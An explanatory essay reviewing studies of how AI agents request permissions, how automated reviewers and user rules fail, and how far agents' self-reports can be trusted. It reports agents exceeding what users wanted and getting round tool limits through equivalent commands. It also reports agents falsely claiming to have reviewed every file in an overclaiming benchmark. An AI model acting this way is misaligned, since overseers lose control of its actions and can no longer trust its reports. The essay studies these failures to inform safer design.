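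The study has other limits. Anthropic designed the comparison and was testing its own product against the default it was about to replace. The testers worked in an artificial codebase, and programmers whose own work was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The automated reviewer still let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands, as the programmer Simon Willison also pointed out when he commented on the results the next day. He accepted that automated review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

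Figures from ordinary use point in a similar direction but are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, users of the coding agent refuse 3% of single permission requests and 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts. A 97% approval rate could come from reflexive clicking or from careful review, since a perfectly attentive person would refuse only 1% of commands if one in a hundred were harmful. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they found a danger. The 39% refusal rate does show that people engage with plans enough to disagree with them. Finding out whether they also catch more errors would take a study that hid a bad step in a plan, as this one hid a bad command among prompts.

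### Handing the approvals to another model

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, except for some such as reading files or editing them inside the project. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve something harmful.

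The review has two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the model reexamines the action, reasoning at length. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process reduced this to 0.4%. But when Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the full process missed 17%, or about nine, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

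In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. The outcome is the same as with escalating commitment in a person, where one approval leads to another that it shouldn't have covered. An owner who let the agent pay $80 to the firm that prints her paper bags has not agreed to pay $8,000 to a new supplier.

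Anthropic describes the change as a large improvement for people who had turned off approvals, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. Few people seem to read that carefully, at least after dozens of requests. In the later article, Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

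The comparison also concerns code. A model that reviews commands can recognise one that deletes a database, because that is nearly always risky. But a 30% cut in the price of a casserole dish may be a blunder or a good way to clear old stock, and a reviewer would have to know the shop to tell.

### How practitioners read requests

Salerno and colleagues used interviews and a survey to collect people's own accounts of how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skimmed them. Many looked at only one part of the request, with 31.8% checking which file it named and 25.2% checking the command or the title. About a fifth approved by default. One interviewee said reading each request defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

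Practitioners pay more attention to some requests than others. Among respondents, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. Two thirds were less willing to approve something that didn't fit the task. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but someone who looks only for the unusual will miss a harmful action that resembles the routine ones, such as a wrong price in the middle of a list of correct ones.

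33.6% of participants said familiarity had made them less careful about permission requests. One interviewee had worried about permissions "quite a bit" at first, but after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher than a third, since people tend not to notice or admit that they have become less careful. The gap between the 70.1% who said they paid close attention to permissions and the 13.6% of testers who stopped a dangerous command suggests the same, although the two studies involved different people and tasks.

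Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect growing trust, but they may also reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. This matters for software that predicts people's permission decisions, like the model that Wu and colleagues built. If the owner approved forty price changes on a busy Friday without reading them, such software could start approving price changes for her from then on.

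The study used interviews and voluntary survey responses, so the researchers relied on participants' descriptions of their own behavior rather than observing it. People with strong opinions about AI agents may also have been more likely to take part. The study therefore shows which habits exist among software practitioners better than it shows how common they are, and it didn't include anyone who runs a shop.

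### Rules that people write in advance

People who stop reading requests could instead set a rule once, while they are fresh, and have it answer later requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions related to a trip. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, such as reading the participant's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

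One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each kind, they could allow it, have the assistant ask first, or forbid it.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
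|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval of overreach when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the estimated saving in total time was too uncertain to conclude that they saved time overall.

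The kind of rule people chose explains most of this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the participant during the day. Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that came back to them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. Some participants had said before the task began that the assistant should never do certain things, but they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that later came up under an "ask" rule.

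Yan specified the comparison of overall blocking rates before collecting the data, but the counts of rules and the approval rates at the moment of asking are exploratory, so they suggest explanations without testing them. The approval rates are also not directly comparable, because people in the first two groups decided on all seven overreaching actions, while people with rules decided only on those covered by their "ask" rules. Anyone who wrote a "never" rule for a kind of action was left out of the approval rate for it, so the remaining answers came from more permissive people. This can't fully explain the difference in approval rates, because the group with rules blocked less overall even when automatic blocks were included.

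Some of the participants with rules were also not randomly assigned. Yan recruited them later to bring the group closer in size to the others. Among the 94 people in the first, randomised round, the gap between having written rules and approving every action was 25 points, slightly larger than in the full sample, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

People may approve more after writing a rule because, having asked to see every purchase, they feel that seeing it on the screen is enough of a safeguard, though the study can't test this. Habituation is an unlikely cause, since these participants saw fewer requests than those who approved everything. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so that feeling didn't indicate what they had let through.

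Not every approval was an error. An assistant that offers travel insurance for $12 has gone beyond its task, but a traveller may welcome the offer. When the assistant asked to phone the airport and confirm the flight, all 31 people with rules who received the request approved it, as did most people in the other groups. A request to read private messages is harder to excuse, but 17 of the 23 people with rules who received it approved it. The day was imaginary, so they exposed no real messages.

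In Yan's second group, the AI model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Anthropic's automated reviewer, by contrast, blocks actions itself. If a reviewer only asks a person to decide, its accuracy at spotting trouble may make little difference, because the person can still approve the action.

### Limits on repeated asking

Even if habituation and escalating commitment had no effect, an agent that repeats a refused request would have a better chance of approval, because it needs only one yes. Suppose that each time it asks to pay suppliers, there is a 10% chance that the owner says yes by mistake, because she is tired or taps the wrong button. The chance that she has said yes at least once is 19% after two requests and 65% after ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

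Android limits repeated permission requests. Since Android 11, if a user refuses an app the same permission twice, the phone no longer shows the dialog when the app asks again. This keeps the app from wearing the user down, and a user who changes her mind can still grant the permission in the phone's settings.

When Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic, after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is available, the session ends. This limit prevents the agent from trying variations until one gets through. However, it sends the hardest cases to the person whose attention was the original problem, although someone who sees such a request once a week may read it more carefully than someone who sees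 one every ten seconds.

A limit on repeated requests fails if the agent can reach the same result with a different request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which AI agents damaged, lost or leaked files, or could have done so. In 77 of them, the controls on an agent's built-in tools didn't cover commands that could do the same thing. For example, an agent that couldn't delete a file with its own tool could run a system command that deleted it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that attaches permissions to the files themselves. When an agent tries to open a protected file, the user can choose "Deny and do not ask again", and the refusal applies however the agent tries to reach the file.

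The shop owner faces the same problem if she refuses to let the agent pay suppliers and it then asks to issue refunds. Both send money out of her account, but a limit on supplier payments would not cover refunds. Sometimes the new request is legitimate, and a refusal may mean only "not this way". Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

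The option not to be asked again is much riskier after a yes than after a no. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the approval prompt offered to stop asking about a general command for editing files. A user who only wanted fewer interruptions could have let the agent use that command on other files without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. These settings make approvals last, as Android's rule does for refusals, but an approval that someone gave while tired needs an expiry date more than a refusal does.

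### Every action or fewer, larger decisions

Requiring approval for every action lets the person stop each one before it happens, and in Yan's experiment it also blocked the most overreach. But the day in that experiment had only 18 actions, which were plainly described, and more than a third of them were unwanted, so participants had reason to stay alert. In real use, there are many more requests and most are harmless, so someone who has approved fifty good ones has little reason to expect that the next will be bad.

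If the shop owner spent ten seconds on each of the week's 600 price changes, approving them would take an hour and forty minutes. Suppose three of the changes are seriously wrong. At the 5% detection rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session, she would miss all three in about 86% of weeks, and at their early rate of 17%, in about 57%. Her own rates could be quite different, since she knows what a saucepan costs, but she would have to do far better than the testers for the reviews to be worth the time.

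The alternative is to ask the user for fewer decisions that each cover more. Zhong and colleagues designed a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together at the end, and asks during the work only about sensitive files. In 112 routine tasks, it required fewer decisions from the user than the existing approach, with the same 99% success rate. In 11 further tasks, the researchers hid a destructive side effect. The agent noticed and reversed it in eight, and in the other three the harmful changes were still on hold, so the user could reject them.

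Someone still has to notice any mistake in the final list. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents and weaknesses that Zhong and colleagues examined. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them enough to judge what they were approving (some reports involved both). People chose to publish these reports, so they don't show how often these problems occur, but they do show that reducing the number of prompts solves only one of them. A list of 600 price changes at the end of the week can be as tiring to review as 600 prompts, and just as uninformative if it shows the new prices without the old ones.

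A decision at the end can also come too late, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the agent misreads a supplier's price list on Monday and no one reviews its work until Sunday, the prices will be wrong for a week, whereas a review on Monday evening would limit the error to one day. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

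The evidence favors asking the owner for fewer decisions when a change can be held back or easily reversed, as long as each decision settles something. Yan's participants made only four decisions in advance, but most of them postponed the real ones. The clearest example is the rule on private information. None of the tasks required the assistant to read any, so "never" would have blocked every unwanted attempt without interfering with the tasks, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". For other kinds of action, "never" rules in the experiment also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

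Supplier payments are different because the owner may not get the money back. It makes sense for her to approve each one separately, and habituation is less of a threat because there are few of them. She might pay five suppliers in a week, far fewer than the fifty prompts after which the testers caught only one dangerous command in twenty. She would lose that advantage if she also had to answer prompts about the 600 prices on the same screen.

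## How the reasons attached to a request change the answer

When the agent asks to pay suppliers, it also tells the shop owner why. The reason shown with a request for access is called a rationale, and it ought to help her decide. But she might be more likely to approve a request just because it comes with a reason, in which case the agent would get as many approvals with a poor reason as with a good one.

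Most of the evidence on this comes from phones. An app that asks for a user's location often states a purpose, but the user can't see what the app does with the location. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the explanations gave an incorrect purpose.

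### An empty reason at a copying machine

In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

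| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favor | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to any request that comes with a reason, and that they consider the reason itself only when agreeing takes some effort.

The groups behind this result were small. For the small favor, 9 of 15 people agreed when they heard no reason and 14 of 15 when they heard the empty one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The published result is statistically significant because it compares people who heard no reason with everyone who heard either kind. For the large favor, more people agreed when they heard the real reason, but the difference fell just short of significance. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. The blog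 post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations of the article. Some were recent, uncritical citations in applied journals, even though Folkes had reopened the question in 1985 with four studies that used the same method.

People at the copying machine in 1978 could see that agreeing to a large request meant standing and waiting, which made them weigh the reason. Answering a permission prompt takes little effort. The shop owner grants access to payments with the same tap as access to a calendar, and any loss comes later. So even if people do think harder about large requests, the owner may not be safer when the agent asks for payments than when it asks for prices.

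### Explanations from phone apps

Soon after iPhone apps became able to explain their permission requests, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues tested such explanations in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (2014). In an online survey, 772 smartphone users responded to requests for six resources, including location. Participants granted more requests when they saw an explanation, whatever its content, according to Berke and Johnson's *Approximate vs Precise* (2026).

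Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, also found that people were more likely to grant a permission when the request came with an explanation. They built interactive imitations of 30 apps, each in four versions. The request appeared either when the app opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it, with or without an explanation. Each of 473 participants tried four apps and said whether they would grant the permission. An explanation multiplied the odds of a yes by 2.73, and waiting until the user reached the feature multiplied them by 1.48. Participants said yes to 74% of requests that appeared at opening without an explanation, and to 92% of requests that appeared at the feature with an explanation.

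Every explanation in that experiment named a specific purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops, so the result doesn't show whether an explanation with no real content would have worked as well. When asked what the explanations had said, participants answered correctly only 49% of the time. 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the explanation, when the app's developer had. Operators could make the same mistake if their software shows an agent's reason in the software's own permission window, where it may look like a neutral description.

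Both studies recorded what people said they would do, but Cao and colleagues recorded real decisions. For 30 days, an app logged every permission that 1,719 people in ten countries and regions granted or refused on their own phones. They refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that came without. The researchers didn't choose which apps gave explanations, and developers who explain their requests may also make more reasonable ones. But the difference remained in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people, apps and types of permission.

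A larger problem is how the study counted refusals. Some apps show their explanation in a separate window with a "Not now" button. If the user taps it, the app never makes the official request, and the main figures don't include the refusal. Cao and colleagues found 540 such cases but left them out because only 15% of apps were affected. Those were the apps that gave explanations, so the omission lowers the refusal rate only for explained requests. The 7.1% is about 128 refusals out of 1,804 explained requests. Adding the 540 makes it 668 out of 2,344, or roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained requests. This correction is rough, because the researchers checked only English messages and some of the 540 came from web pages rather than apps, but it is large enough that the study can't establish that explanations make people refuse less.

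Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, ran the largest of these experiments and found that the explanations did not detectably change participants' choices. They asked 2,579 American Android users to imagine that a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-hailing app wanted their location. They randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, an informative one, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality"), or one that mentioned advertising.

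The type of app mattered far more than the explanation. Only 2.4% of participants refused the ride-hailing app, compared with 16.9% for the news app and 42.9% for the wallpaper app. Afterwards, just 32% could identify the last explanation they had seen. The explanations had no detectable effect on this more attentive group either, but the researchers could check this only for the ride-hailing app, which hardly anyone refused.

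It is unclear why explanations raised approval in 2014 and 2021 but not in 2026. Phone users may have learned to ignore them, much as they get used to the prompts themselves. Another possible reason is that Berke and Johnson tested only the location permission, while the earlier studies covered several. In both the 2014 and 2026 experiments, an informative explanation worked no better than an empty one.

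Participants seem to have relied on what they already knew, such as that a driver has to find the person who ordered the ride. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern on real phones: people refused 26.9% of requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had expected. Such knowledge is less useful to the shop owner, because an agent that does many jobs could plausibly need almost any kind of access. It isn't fully reliable for phone users either, since more than half of Berke and Johnson's participants gave their location to a wallpaper app that didn't need it.

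### Promises and polite wording

*The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) compared different wordings of a reason. Each of 960 participants saw four of 320 versions and decided whether to let an imaginary app use the camera, location, microphone or storage. A specific purpose, such as scanning documents, didn't get significantly more approvals than the vague "for the app to work correctly".

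Under the model in the paper, a typical participant would approve the plainest wording of a permission request about 64% of the time. Adding "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" raises this to about 72%, although participants had no proof that it was true. A reminder that they could change permissions at any time raises it to about 69%. Beginning with "We would like" lowers it to about 56%, which the researchers suspect is because it makes the permission sound optional.

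The promise also made people feel better informed, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.16 when the request gave a specific purpose. Even mentioning the privacy policy on the company's website had a slight effect, though it told them nothing about the request. An operator who feels well informed after reading an agent's reasons may therefore just be reassured.

The shop's agent could easily write that it will pay only genuine bills and that the owner can withdraw the permission at any time. The first is a promise the agent hasn't backed with any proof. The second may be true, but withdrawing the permission won't bring back money the agent has already sent.

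### When an AI model answers the pop-up

Agents that operate phones or computers also receive permission requests from other software, and may answer them without asking anyone. For example, a shop's agent might install a program that prints shipping labels and then let it read the whole customer list.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four AI models handle such requests. The researchers inserted imitation Android permission windows into 67 tasks, such as setting an alarm. Some permissions were necessary, such as notifications, without which the alarm wouldn't ring. Others were unnecessary, such as microphone access to let the user stop the alarm by voice. A model should have refused the unnecessary ones or left them to the user, but the Gemini model allowed 69% of them, Qwen 56%, Doubao 27% and GPT-5 26%.

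The researchers then kept the permission and its justification the same and changed only the app that asked. During a calendar task, the models granted the request 26 out of 32 times when it came from the calendar app and 0 out of 32 times when it came from a music player. During a music task, they granted it 9 out of 32 times for the calendar app and 12 out of 32 times for the music player, so they didn't favor the calendar app in general.

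Another test changed only the task and kept the whole window the same. The calendar app asked for the user's contacts so that the user could share playlists, an odd thing for a calendar to do. The models allowed this 6 times out of 41 during a music task and 43 times out of 56 during a calendar task, and all four allowed it more often during the calendar task. A better match between the reason and the task can't explain the increase, because sharing playlists has more to do with music than with calendars. The experiment never changed the reason alone, so it doesn't show whether a better one would persuade a model.

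A model that answers permission requests while it works on a task can therefore give different answers to the same request, depending on the task. The paper suggests leaving permission decisions to a separate part of the system, but it didn't test this. Claude Code has a separate automated reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's explanations.

When the researchers told each model to check whether the task required the permission, Gemini's unnecessary approvals fell from 69% to 23%, and it still granted 94% of the necessary ones. But the same instruction cut GPT-5's necessary approvals from 68% to 35%. A stricter four-step checklist almost eliminated unnecessary approvals in all four models, but Gemini then granted only 32% of the necessary ones. An operator who hands these decisions to a model would have to test it on permissions the work needs as well as on ones it should refuse.

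### Three parts of a rationale

A rationale can contain up to three claims: why the agent needs the access, how the agent will use it, and what good will come of it. The operator can often check the need by looking at her own records or at what the agent can't do without the access. She may not have to trust what the agent says about how it will use the access, because the surrounding system can restrict it to that use. The benefit is a prediction, which she often can't check even afterwards.

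Suppose the shop's agent writes: "I need access to payments to keep our suppliers happy and build on the 12% rise in sales. I will use it only for legitimate bills." Nearly all of this describes benefits or good intentions. A more useful request would be: "Invoices 2207 ($410) and 2213 ($265) from our enamelware supplier are due on Friday. I can read them but not pay them. I am asking for permission until Friday night to pay these two, to the account you already have on file."

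| Part of the rationale | First version | Rewritten version | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agent needs access | To keep suppliers happy | Two invoices are due and it can't pay them | Compare both invoices with her orders and deliveries |
| What it will do | Pay "legitimate bills" | Pay $675 in total to one known account by Friday | Set the amount, payee and end date in the payment system |
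| What good will come of it | Build on a 12% rise in sales | Not mentioned | Leave it out of this decision |

In the rewritten version, the owner can check the need in a few minutes. She should use her own order records, because the agent may have taken the invoices from a fraudulent email. She can also ask whether less access would be enough. If the agent could prepare the two payments for her to release, it wouldn't need permission to send money.

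A stated use is reliable only to the extent that a limit enforces it. If her bank can restrict the agent to one payee and $675, she doesn't have to trust the agent's promise. Otherwise, the sentence about Friday night gives her no more assurance than the phone apps' promise not to collect data.

The request leaves out the 12% because that figure doesn't affect whether these two bills are due. The agent may have a good argument that paying on time will bring better terms from the supplier, but the owner can decide about the bills without it.

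The rewritten request also has a drawback. Specific reasons made participants in *The Power of Words* feel better informed. Invoice numbers look convincing even if nobody opens the invoices, but the details protect the owner only if she checks them.

### From one-line explanations to an agent's arguments

The explanations in the phone experiments were a sentence or two long, and the researchers wrote them in advance. The experiments did not test an agent that writes a new reason for each request and each reader. Such an agent can remind a shop owner of the casserole dish that sold out last week, answer her objection, and try a different argument after she refuses.

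Tailored reasons could have more influence than the phone results suggest. About two thirds of Berke and Johnson's participants couldn't identify the last explanation they had seen, and text that people don't take in can hardly persuade them. An owner who exchanges messages with her agent every day probably reads more of what it writes, so its arguments, good or bad, are more likely to persuade her. The finding that content hardly matters may therefore not apply to her. But she can also ask the agent which invoice it means and look it up, whereas a phone user can't question a pop-up.

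The stakes also differ, because most of the phone studies asked people about imaginary apps, and people may be more careful with their own money. However, there is only weak evidence that people weigh reasons more closely when requests are larger, and it comes from a situation in which the burden was immediate.

The effect of unproven promises seems more likely to carry over to agents, because an agent can make the same promises in the same words. The confusion about who wrote the reason also seems more likely to carry over. Software could reduce both problems by showing the requested action, amount, recipient and end date in fixed fields filled in from the permission itself, with the agent's argument underneath and labelled as the agent's.

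## What an AI system's account of its own work is worth as evidence

Labelling an argument as the agent's tells the shop owner where it came from, but she still has to decide how far to believe it. Suppose the agent reports that it compared all 600 of this week's prices with the purchase costs. The report's value as evidence depends on how likely the agent would have been to send the same message after comparing only half of them. If it would have been just as likely, the message gives her no evidence that it compared them all, however detailed and confident the wording is.

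### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a report if it is true divided by its probability if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a short form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1.

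Say the owner thinks there is an even chance that the latest price changes helped. If the agent reports success after 90% of changes that help and 30% of changes that don't, the ratio of those rates is 3. A report of success should then move her odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If it reports success 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes two agent designs whose reports were equally uninformative, because they always recorded "success" when they finished a task, whatever the outcome.

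A more exact or emphatic report is stronger evidence only if the agent would be less likely to produce it when the claim is false. An agent can write "sales rose by 12.3%" as easily as "sales rose by 12%", so the extra digit doesn't make the report stronger evidence.

### What agents claimed to have read

Estimating a likelihood ratio requires comparing what the agent reported with what really happened in many cases. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) does this for one kind of work. Its test, OverclaimBench, measures overclaiming, defined as reporting work or a degree of completion that the agent's own record contradicts. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is overclaiming, even if its conclusions are right. The definition doesn't require guessing what the agent intended.

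The agents had to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The five tasks were auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, vetting mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from its backlog. Each collection contained between 100 and 519 files, few enough for the models to process all at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agents to lie and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

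Smyth and colleagues used a lenient measure. They counted a file as touched if a single line that appeared in no other file showed up in the results of the agent's tools. An AI model then compared each final report with the list of touched files. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs:

- In 366 runs (32.1%), the agent touched every file. In the other 774 (67.9%), it left at least one unread.
- Of those 774 incomplete reviews, 409 (52.8%) explicitly claimed to be complete.
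- Another 213 (27.5%) didn't mention the gap, and 152 (19.6%) admitted it.

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims completeness or does not mention the gap. By that standard, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

On these counts, an agent's claim that its review was complete raises the probability that it was from 32% to at most about 47%. Of the 1,140 reviews, 366 were complete and 774 were not, and the agents claimed completeness in 409 of the incomplete ones. The counts don't include how many of the 366 complete reviews came with the claim, so the 47% rests on the assumption most favorable to the agents, that all of them did. In that case, the claim was about 1.9 times as likely after a complete review as after an incomplete one, but only 366 of the 775 reviews that agents called complete were complete, slightly less than half. If only 80% of the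 complete reviews had come with the claim, the probability would be about 42%.

A report that mentions no gap is weaker evidence. If no complete run wrongly admitted a gap, then 988 runs raised no concern about coverage, and 366 of those (37%) were complete. On the same assumption, an admission is very strong evidence, because agents made one only when the review was incomplete. The shop owner can therefore believe "I checked 400 of the 600 prices" more readily than "I checked all 600".

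The models differed considerably. The last column below uses the same assumption as the calculation above.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed completeness | Chance that a claim of completeness was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
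| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 51% |
| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 47% |

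Each model has 100 runs except Gemini, which has 40 because it refused the three code tasks. Grok's 69% is the least certain figure in the table, because a model that rarely claims completeness after an incomplete review may also rarely claim it after a complete one, in which case the assumption fails. Grok was hardly more open than the others, since it did not mention the gap in 54 runs. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to mislead after leaving a review incomplete.

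Accessing a file also doesn't mean reading all of it. In only 19.3% of all runs, the AI system read every line that the researchers could measure. If "complete" means reading everything, the chance that a claim of completeness was true falls to roughly 28%.

### What the false claims concealed

To find out whether the unread files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reported success while it was failing. Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects they could have found. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times that rate, and runs with no mention of the unread files missed 42.0%.

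Runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%. Admitting the gap didn't improve the work, but readers could tell from the admission that someone still had to look for problems. Even agents that truthfully claimed their work was complete missed about a third of the defects. When all the evidence for a defect had passed through an agent's tools, the agent reported it 83.2% of the time.

A further 1,200 runs with six of the models show how a claim can become more credible without the agent becoming more honest. In half of the runs, the agent had to hand parts of the review to subagents, helper agents that it starts and directs. In the other half, it had to work alone. With helpers, 405 of 600 reviews touched every file, compared with 258 of 600 without. False claims of completeness fell from 207 to 98, mostly because fewer reviews were incomplete.

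On the same assumption as before, a claim of completeness was true about 55% of the time without helpers and 81% with them, but the likelihood ratio rose only from about 1.7 to 2.0. Most of the improvement came from the work being complete more often. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8% because more of them didn't mention the gap. An operator can therefore have good reason to believe an agent that does its work well, even though its reports add little to what she would have expected without them.

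None of these percentages apply directly to a kitchenware shop. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because smaller and simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. They used only five tasks and developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. An agent that changes twenty prices may report its work much more accurately, but the owner can't assume this, and checking 600 prices is closer to the long, tedious reviews in the test.

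### Ten assurances about the same fact

Suppose an operator asks an agent ten times whether it read every file, and it answers yes each time. The operator can multiply the odds of a complete review by 1.9 for each answer only if the answers' errors are independent, meaning that one false yes doesn't make the next more likely. Doing so would raise the probability of a complete review from 32% to more than 99%.

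Answers from one agent about one piece of work are seldom independent. If the agent wrote "all files reviewed" in its notes too early and checks those notes each time it is asked, it will say yes again whether or not the review was complete. The second answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, as do the eight after it, so the chance stays at 47%.

Repeated answers also have limited value as evidence when only some of the agent's errors share a cause. Suppose the agent has a mistaken note of this kind in 40% of incomplete reviews, and its other false answers are independent slips. Repeating the question will eventually expose the slips, but it will never expose the note. However many times the agent answers yes, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the chance that the review is complete can't exceed about 54%.

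Several agents' reports can agree because they share a cause. Two copies of one model may misread an ambiguous price list in the same way, and a main agent may pass on what its subagents told it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. An agent that reports "All five assistants confirmed the prices" may therefore be repeating five unverified statements.

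The shop agent's three reports of a 12% rise concern different changes, so they are separate claims. But if the agent always compares each month with the previous one, the run-up to Christmas could inflate all three. The owner would learn more from evidence with a different source of error, such as her bank statement, than from a fourth report.

### When good news pays whether or not it is true

An agent may also report success after failure because its training rewarded good news. Economists have studied a similar problem between people, called cheap talk, which means messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and that the listener can't directly verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, in which a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium,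 where neither could do better by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

For example, suppose the best weekly advertising budget for the shop is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the amount and the owner doesn't. She wants to spend exactly the best amount, while the agent always prefers $100 more. If she believed the exact figures it gave her, the agent would add $100 to each, so she can't take them at face value.

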